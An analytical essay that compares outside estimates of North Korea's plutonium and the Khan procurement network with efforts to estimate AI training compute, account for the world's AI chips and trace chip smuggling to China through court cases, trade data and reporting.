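The formula uses a reactor's thermal power, which is typically three to five times its electrical output. North Korea calls Yongbyon a 5 MW reactor, but that is its electrical output. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Small Yongbyon Nuclear Reactor* (2014), North Korea adopted the electrical figure in the early 1990s, while denying that the plutonium was for weapons. Anyone who put 5 MW into the formula would underestimate plutonium production, at 1.3 kg a year.

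US intelligence analysts used overhead photographs and environmental samples to estimate the reactor's thermal power at 30 MW. North Korea later told the IAEA that it had designed the reactor for 25 MW, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*. If that was true, the estimate was 20% too high, which is a good result for a reactor no outsider had visited.

The same intelligence analysts said the reactor made about two bombs' worth of plutonium a year. A 30 MW reactor running continuously would make just under 10 kg a year, so they must have assumed less than 5 kg per bomb. The 2024 paper counts 6 kg as about one weapon's worth. Estimates in kilograms are easier to compare because they don't depend on how much plutonium each bomb is assumed to need.

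### How long the reactor ran

The capacity factor was harder to estimate than the power. At 80% of capacity, the reactor would have made 53 kg by spring 1994, but Albright reports that few people believed it had run so well. US officials said it had trouble in its first years. He therefore also estimated the plutonium from burn-up, the energy that each tonne of fuel had released. The core held about 48 tonnes of uranium, and he considered burn-ups from 400 to 800 megawatt-days per tonne. The midpoint gives roughly:

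48 tonnes × 600 megawatt-days per tonne × 0.9 g ≈ 26 kg

His published estimate was 25 kg, plus or minus 8 kg, enough for four or five weapons. If North Korea had never replaced the core, that estimate implies the reactor had averaged about 40% of full power since 1986, half the capacity factor in the first calculation. The Institute for Science and International Security later put the plutonium in these fuel rods at 27 to 29 kg, well inside the earlier range. Albright worked at the institute, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that the first estimate remained plausible as his group learned more.

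People disagreed much more about whether North Korea had already removed some fuel. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged rods in a single campaign in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped the insides of the boxes where technicians had handled the plutonium and measured americium, which builds up as plutonium ages. The results indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the separated plutonium, which implied that North Korea had processed more fuel than it had declared. However, the inspectors could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

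Outside estimates of the missing plutonium started from a reactor shutdown in 1989. The US defense secretary said publicly that it lasted 100 days, though a US official later put it closer to 70. Albright calculated that North Korea could have unloaded between half and all of the core, which would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *NRDC Nuclear Notebook*, the State Department estimated 6 to 8 kg and the CIA 8 to 9 kg, while South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts gave much higher figures. The American estimates are close together, but they corroborate each other only weakly because Albright took several of his inputs from US officials.

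Measuring the fuel could have largely settled the matter. In 1994 the IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from chosen positions in the core to see whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the reactor within weeks, using a machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and refused to let inspectors select the rods. Once the rods were in the storage pond, nobody could tell where in the core each had come from, so the measurements would have meant little.

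Commercial satellite images have since made it easier to tell when a reactor is running. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* (2005) estimated that the reactor had made 5 to 7 kg of plutonium a year after restarting in early 2003, and used commercial images to confirm reports that it shut down in April 2005. Monitors also look for cooling water flowing out of a reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) reported that the last outflow visible in the summer of 2025 at a newer and larger reactor at Yongbyon was on 8 August. This matches the IAEA director general's statement that the reactor had run until early August, although the IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea and also relies heavily on satellite images. Flowing water shows that a reactor is running, but gives little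 idea of how much power it is producing.

Nobody outside North Korea has verified its total plutonium stock. Civilian estimates have passed partial checks on the reactor's power and operating dates, but the estimated total depends on records that North Korea has not made available for a full audit.

### Why enriched uranium is harder to estimate

Outsiders know less about North Korea's enriched uranium than about its plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) explains that years of negotiations over plutonium had revealed many details about the reactor and the separation plant, while North Korea kept its enrichment program extremely secret.

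Physics also makes enrichment easier to hide. Centrifuges use little electricity compared with the heat a reactor gives off, and they can run in an ordinary industrial building. An analyst would have to estimate the output roughly like this:

enriched uranium (kg) = centrifuges × separative work per machine per year × years ÷ separative work needed per kg

None of these inputs is easy to observe. Analysts measured the halls at Natanz and worked out how many centrifuges would fit, but they couldn't tell from this how many Iran had installed or how well they worked. The last term depends on the plant's purpose, since weapons-grade uranium takes far more separative work per kilogram than reactor fuel. North Korea was building a reactor that needed enriched fuel, so its centrifuges could have been supplying that reactor, a weapons program or both.

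The effect on the estimates is large. The Institute for Science and International Security (2012) estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for 6 to 18 weapons, with a midpoint of 12. When it added enriched uranium, its central estimates ranged from 12 weapons, if North Korea had made no weapons-grade uranium, to 23.

Estimating AI training is more like estimating enrichment than plutonium production, because a data center's heat does not show whether its chips are doing permitted or forbidden work.

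### Estimating a training run from the chips

Analysts have two ways to estimate training compute. One is to multiply out the chips, as in the earlier example of a 10^25 FLOP run. For a run on 100,000 H100s lasting 90 days at 35% utilization (the share of peak speed that the developer achieves):

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The multiplication is simple, but an outsider usually has to guess several of the inputs. The table varies one input at a time over illustrative ranges.

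| Input | Low value | High value | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 120,000 | 2.2 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Days | 60 | 120 | 1.8 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Utilization | 25% | 45% | 1.9 to 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Peak speed per chip | 10^15 (16-bit) | 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 2.7 to 5.4 × 10^26 |

The run used about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP if every input is at its low value, and about 1.1 × 10^27, eleven times as much, if every input is at its high value. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If an analyst knows that the run used 16-bit arithmetic, and the errors in the other three inputs are independent, the combined range is about 1.5 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

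Whether this estimate is precise enough depends on the threshold. Even with the lowest inputs, the run used at least ten times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a monitor could say with confidence that the developer should have notified the Commission. If the limit were 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same evidence would not show whether the developer had complied.

Monitors can sometimes estimate limits for the inputs. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. At that length, the 100,000 chips in the example would do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a reasonable ceiling for a company racing to release products, but a state secretly breaking an agreement might be willing to train for longer. Epoch could find or estimate the training duration of only 38 frontier language models released after 2020, so even this basic input is often missing.

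A training run can also use more compute than one data center can supply. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company trained that model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. A monitor could therefore underestimate a run's compute by counting the chips at one site, and would probably overestimate it by counting all of the company's chips.

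### Estimating it from the model and its data

The second method counts the operations that training requires. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The usual approximation is therefore:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

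Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only those. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained the underlying model on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is close to the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. It also allows a rough check against the first method. At 35% utilization, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.6 million H100-hours, or 2,000 chips running for 55 days. If a developer claimed to have used far less hardware than that, it would need to explain at least one of its figures.

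Anyone can easily verify a published model's parameter count by inspecting the model file. The file doesn't include the number of training tokens, so outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's figure. Outsiders normally have neither number for a closed model, which customers can use but not download.

The formula is also less reliable for post-training, when developers refine a model already trained on a large body of text. Developers now do much of this by having the model attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Those attempts use compute, but inspecting the finished model does not reveal how many there were.

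### How much the public estimates cover

Outsiders have nevertheless published estimates of training compute for many models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. As of September 2026, Epoch's summary of its main findings listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run that size would take 165 days on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilization, or about half that with 8-bit arithmetic.

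Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by September 2026 would have been around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their size. The summary may also be out of date, since it names a data center that was by then no longer first in Epoch's own database.

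It is therefore hard to say much about the training compute of the closed models of 2026, even though customers can test their abilities. Epoch AI has tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and its *Data Insights* compares their scores on mathematics and software engineering. But Grok 4 was still listed as the largest known training run, which suggests that Epoch had not published an estimate above 5 × 10^26 FLOP for either model.

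Disclosure about hardware is patchy too. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, found no information on which chips developers had used for at least 40% of the top models it examined. The training hardware is known for only 38% of the closed models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Even the number of chips available to a developer can be very uncertain. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

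### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

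Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction mainly to post-training. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

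OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training problems. It was under competitive pressure to release something soon, and Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outside inference because OpenAI has not published the figures.

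OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its main model shrank. A monitor who assumed that training runs grow with a company's computing capacity would have greatly overestimated the compute used to train GPT-5. The mistake would be similar to assuming that the Yongbyon reactor always ran at 80% of capacity.

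The case also shows how much an estimate depends on the definition of training compute. Epoch AI counts only the final run, but it thinks the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. A developer might also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute for training the large one. An agreement would have to settle these questions. Otherwise, nobody could say whether a developer was over the limit, and a developer could stay under it by moving work out of the final run.

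### What a training run leaves behind

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and inspectors can weigh it. It also carries evidence of how it was made, which let the IAEA date North Korea's separation campaigns a year or more afterward. A state that hides its plutonium must still store it, along with radioactive waste that is hard to dispose of.

A training run produces a file that anyone with access can copy, so destroying one copy doesn't undo the run. The file's size shows roughly how many parameters the model has, but a model trained on 1 trillion tokens and one trained on 15 trillion can have files of the same size. The best evidence of how much compute a developer used is in its logs, which it can delete. North Korea also destroyed evidence when it mixed up the fuel rods at Yongbyon, but the plutonium was still in the pond, where inspectors could keep watching it.

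A limit on training is therefore hard for outsiders to check after the fact. Chips are more comparable to fissile material because they last for years and someone has to own and house them.

### Accounting for chips

Nuclear inspectors routinely compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain. They call the difference material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

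The difference is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the equipment. By North Korea's account, its damaged rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, and it recovered about 90. The rest went into waste or stayed in the equipment. Inspectors therefore check whether such losses and measurement errors can explain the whole difference.

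In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) do a similar calculation for the world's AI chips, using Epoch's estimates of how many have been sold and who bought them.

| Category | Millions |
|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |

They expect that researchers could trace much of the last two categories as well, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s running at 35% utilization could do 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days, more than five times the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

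Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips almost certainly counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's capacity at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different, since a newer chip counts as several H100s and an older one as a fraction of one.

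Most of the untraced chips are probably not missing. Epoch AI does not have a full breakdown of the buyers in its "Other" category, which, according to its *FAQ*, includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, and computing projects backed by governments outside the United States. CoreWeave alone had 850 MW of active data center capacity.

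The remaining million is also small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Epoch derives its sales figures mostly from what chip companies report to investors, and its 90% interval for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is wider than the whole unexplained amount. On 15 April 2026, Epoch corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to "Other", according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). Researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the remainder. A nuclear inspector would not treat a difference no larger than a known bookkeeping error as a sign of diversion.

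Delivery times add further uncertainty to the balance. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a newsletter from May 2026, assumes that chips take about one quarter to go from sale to operation. On that assumption, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million, nearly as many as Koopmanschap and Barten list without a named owner, could have been in transit, in warehouses or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out chips that manufacturers have made but not sold.

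Smuggled chips have usually had a legitimate buyer first, so the balance may list them under the wrong owner, which is worse than not accounting for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million that China acquired officially gives China about 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* later estimated national shares from customs records and domestic production, and found that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The two estimates cover somewhat different periods, but their agreement on China's share is encouraging because they start from largely different records.

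A hidden cluster could also exceed the million because knowing that a company owns a chip does not show where the chip is. A company could put some of its known stock in an undeclared building, so a government that controlled a large chip owner would not need to buy any untraced chips. By November 2026, Epoch had located data centers with only about 45% of global computing capacity.

How precise the balance must be depends on the agreement. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, about 320 H100s could exceed the main training limit in ninety days. That is one part in 63,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025, whereas the Oracle correction alone was one part in twenty. The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped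 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, about twice the unexplained million. A civilian balance can show whether a country has roughly 5% or 50% of the world's computing capacity, but it cannot rule out a violation of a strict treaty.

Official inspectors could do much better, and in one respect their task would be easier than that of nuclear inspectors. They could count chips exactly, because chips are separate objects that a manufacturer can number, whereas plutonium dissolved in a tank always has to be measured. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored data center. They consider this feasible because one company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Civilians could help check the declared totals. Epoch AI already estimates how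 much packaging capacity and memory the main chip designers use. If a country declared far fewer chips than could be made from its suppliers' components, it would have to explain the difference.

Tracking new chips would not account for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. An agreement would have to start with declarations of existing stocks, and Koopmanschap and Barten think finding undeclared chips would be the hardest part of enforcement. The IAEA had the same difficulty in North Korea in 1992. Its inspectors could watch the reactor from then on, but they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated before they arrived.

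## Tracing nuclear procurement networks and AI chip smuggling

Monitors have to trace purchases to learn how a particular chip reached an undeclared building, because a count of the world's chips cannot show this. People outside government have traced purchases of nuclear equipment since the 1970s.

### How analysts trace nuclear purchases

A state that wants to enrich uranium in secret usually has to buy some of the equipment abroad, so analysts look for orders of parts with unusual specifications. Centrifuge motors, for example, need alternating current at a much higher frequency than the 50 or 60 hertz of the public grid. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their export rules, therefore controls certain frequency changers that produce current at 600 hertz or more. Some ordinary industries also use these devices, so an order for them is a reason to investigate the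 buyer but doesn't prove there is an enrichment program.

Customs records can show who shipped the goods, to whom and under what description. Company registries show who owns the buyer and when it was founded, which matters if a trading firm placed a very large order a month after opening. Seized goods can show that the description was false. Court files are often the richest source, because prosecutors can obtain emails, purchase orders and bank records that civilians can't, but these files exist only for networks that the authorities have already caught.

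### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and supplier names back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment program. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Outsiders exposed some of Pakistan's own purchases early. In 1978 a British member of Parliament, Frank Allaun, asked ministers about a British factory's sale of frequency changers to Pakistan, supposedly for a textile mill. The next year the German broadcaster ZDF reported that Khan had taken enrichment secrets from the Netherlands. But the network's sales to other countries stayed largely out of public view until intelligence agencies broke it up.

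President George W. Bush gave the official account in a speech in February 2004. American and British intelligence had identified a shipment of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, followed it to Dubai, and watched workers transfer it to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship in October 2003 and found the parts in containers listed on the manifest as used machine parts. Libya announced that December that it was giving up its weapons program, then told inspectors a great deal about its suppliers.

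Civilians contributed more once the network was public. Malaysian police published a report on the factory, whose owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland handled cases against several of the suppliers. Journalists and analysts, including Albright, combined this material with the IAEA's findings to work out who had made which parts. The record still has gaps, partly because the Swiss government had many of the files in its case destroyed, saying they included weapon designs. One defendant in that case, Urs Tinner, said he had been helping the CIA.

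The network had been selling for more than fifteen years when the ship was stopped. Outsiders had known Khan's name and methods since 1979, but this did not lead them to his customers. Intelligence agencies found the shipment, and civilians explained how the network had worked.

### What the US chip controls prohibit

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia's A100, H100 and newer Blackwell chips cannot be exported there, while the H20 and H200 can be sold with case-by-case approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The controls also cover companies that have their headquarters in China or a Chinese parent company, wherever they operate.

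Until November 2026, the rules let exporters send the chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license and let Chinese companies rent computing from data centers there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The offense was usually moving the hardware on to China. Sellers there could then trade it fairly openly because, as Epoch AI notes, selling the controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

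These are one country's export rules, and other governments don't always help enforce them. Singapore, for example, does not enforce unilateral US controls, although it prosecutes fraud by companies that lie to suppliers. Its police have charged four people and four companies in such cases, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. An AI agreement might require transit states to cooperate, which they have no duty to do now.

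### The American prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a typical route with three steps: a shell company buys the chips, forged papers list a false end user, and a broker in Southeast Asia ships the chips on to China. The four cases it covers differ greatly in size.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion in servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, at least $510 million of them sent on to China | Three people charged in March 2026; one pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty, one is at large |
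| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | More than $300 million in servers | Owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million in chips exported or attempted | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; $3.89 million in payments from China | Charges date from November 2025 |

Dennis adds these up to about $974 million, but the total is only a rough guide because it mixes the value of goods, attempted exports and payments. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases and mentions that a judge excluded key evidence in one of them.

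The Earthmade case shows how court files can add evidence missing from shipping records. The company's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly told manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. A packing list showed 27 servers with H100s, bought for about $7.6 million, going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. That was a legal destination, and an outsider with the shipping record might have looked no further. Prosecutors also had an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

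In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors as well as customs officers. Super Micro is a California server maker, and prosecutors have not charged the company. Its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025, but prosecutors say these were dummies and the real machines had already gone to China. They also cite a recording from that December, made the day before Commerce Department inspectors were due, that shows a contractor named Willy Sun and his associates using a hair dryer to swap the servers' serial-number stickers, according to EconoTimes. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

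Asian authorities have found further shipments. In an August 2026 indictment naming nine people, Taiwanese prosecutors say that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. In Malaysia, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers in June and 30 in October. Shippers had declared both loads as ordinary components. Officials link the suspected group to at least five cases and more than $25 million in goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. China is the most likely destination, but officials have not said where the servers were going or which chips they found.

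### What reporters and researchers found

Reporters learned much of what they know about chip smuggling by talking to sellers. In mid-2024, The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, according to Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors that July and spoke to 25, and The New York Times found a similar number in August. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion in chips had entered China in about three months, after the United States temporarily blocked sales of the H20.

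Researchers using trade data found much smaller amounts. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a research group, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found restricted chips in Chinese university purchases. One Hong Kong importer accounted for $8.7 million on one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's summary, and some records had suspiciously round values or no entry for weight or freight.

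C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents name. Its search would miss a smuggler who labels servers as "adapter modules", as Hao Global did. The $13.4 million is less than 3% of what prosecutors say reached China in the Super Micro case alone. Public trade data therefore seems to reveal mostly the smugglers who label their goods accurately.

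The largest civilian investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing. Bloomberg compared what Megaspeed had bought with what Nvidia had seen at its data centers:

136,000 chips imported − 86,000 chips cataloged ≈ 50,000 chips unaccounted for

This is a nuclear inspector's material balance applied to a single company. It is more useful than a global balance because the analyst can ask one owner to explain the difference. Warehousing might explain some of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation. He added that Nvidia had come to suspect Megaspeed didn't want it to look at every box, and that Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

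The Information has since gone further, alleging that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips. Megaspeed remains a serious but unconfirmed lead until somebody shows where the missing chips went.

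### Estimates of the whole trade

Counting only known cases would understate AI chip smuggling, because most successful smugglers presumably go unnoticed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) expected that China-linked buyers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024, but the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. By CNAS's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024.

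The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI, which reused most of these inputs for 2024, takes 38 to 150 sellers, each with 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Using the geometric midpoint of each range gives:

75 sellers × 1,560 chips a year ≈ 117,000 chips

This is close to CNAS's median, which comes from thousands of random draws. The highest figure for sales per seller is almost sixty times the lowest, while the highest number of sellers is only four times the lowest, so better evidence on how much a typical seller sells would narrow the estimate more than another count of sellers.

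Epoch's own estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, combines this market model with a calculation based on publicly alleged cases. Those cases total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts that figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%. This calculation gives a median of about 530,000, compared with about 700,000 from the market model.

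The rough agreement between these estimates is only limited reassurance. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch based its rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips were diverted. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it built on the CNAS figure for 2024. The estimates are good evidence that the trade involves hundreds of thousands of chips, or at least many tens of thousands, but they are too imprecise to show whether it grew or shrank by a third last year.

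### Using customs data

Customs data can be used to estimate chip flows without relying on sellers or prosecutors. Epoch AI launched a database of chip imports in October 2026 and updated it on 12 November, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. The database combines customs records from around the world with domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. Its main result is the lopsided split between the United States and China described earlier.

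The same kind of data can reveal smuggling if two countries report the same trade differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared server shipments from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025:

$3.8 billion recorded by China − $0.6 billion recorded by Malaysia = $3.2 billion

Smuggling would produce such a gap, because an exporter has a reason to lie to Malaysian officials, while the importer has less to fear from Chinese officials. The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport fit this explanation, since shippers had declared the servers as something else. But countries' trade figures often differ even without smuggling. Goods can pass through a free-trade zone without entering the exporting country's statistics, and the two countries' officials may record different values or origins for the same goods. Customs codes also don't show which chips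 a server contains.

The 27 servers in the Earthmade case were priced at about $280,000 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. With eight chips per server, that is about 90,000 chips, about a fifth of the 466,000 physical chips in Epoch's median estimate through 2025. The real number could well be lower, because servers with newer chips cost more. The result is plausible given the other estimates, but it doesn't confirm any of them.

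This method depends on the importing state publishing accurate figures. China has had little reason to hide the imports, because the trade breaks American law but not Chinese law. A state that had promised to limit its chips would have a strong reason to change or withhold its customs records, so the gap might disappear when monitors needed it.

### Nvidia's account of the smuggling

Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed. In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the chips leaked several sales after Nvidia sold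 them, in a supply chain too complicated to track fully, and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips.

Jensen Huang's account of Megaspeed changed within two days. He told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips, but he told the Senate only that he had not believed it was doing so. Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the later wording would remain true even if investigators found diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors. He replied that his statements had been truthful.

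After Lui's arrest, Nvidia also called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. But the prices reporters have collected suggest that sellers who avoid arrest can profit. One trader's chips, worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $103 million, and Epoch AI thinks a markup of 50% to 100% is possible in general.

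Huang's explanation that the chips are diverted several sales down the supply chain is plausible, and the court cases support it. It also means that Nvidia can't reliably say where its chips are, so its earlier statement that it had found no diversion is weak evidence that there was none. Its sales figures by country are similarly weak evidence of where the chips end up.

### How the two trades differ

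Intercepting shipments should slow a secret computing program less than it slowed Libya's enrichment program. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges with roughly a hundred parts each, so its suppliers had to make about a million parts, and a shortage of any one type could stop the whole plant. A server, by contrast, works as soon as someone plugs it in. If customs officers seize one shipment in ten, the buyer still has a working cluster, but it is a tenth smaller.

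Smuggled chips are also harder to tell from legal ones. A centrifuge rotor has almost no use besides enriching uranium, so the containers on the BBC China were almost proof in themselves. An H100 in Kuala Lumpur could belong to a bank, a university or a smuggler. An investigator who finds it must also show who owns it and where it is going.

Chip smugglers can sell to hundreds of buyers in an active resale market, whereas the Khan network sold to a few governments. But traders who want many customers have to advertise, which makes them easier to trace. Reporters reached sellers through their advertising, and some sellers let them see sales contracts or photographs of chips already in China. Civilian monitors of nuclear procurement have rarely had such easy access to sellers.

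Manufacturers may have some influence after the sale, because buyers of expensive servers want repairs, software updates and help with installation. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff. Libya also depended on its suppliers, since it could not make the centrifuges itself. But the resale prices suggest that Chinese buyers expect to manage without official support. There is little public evidence on how often their machines fail.

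Cloud rental makes the largest difference because nobody has to move a chip. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centers there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarizes. The CNAS and Epoch estimates leave out this kind of access. Researchers have also reported signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but such signs would not show which country the chips were in.

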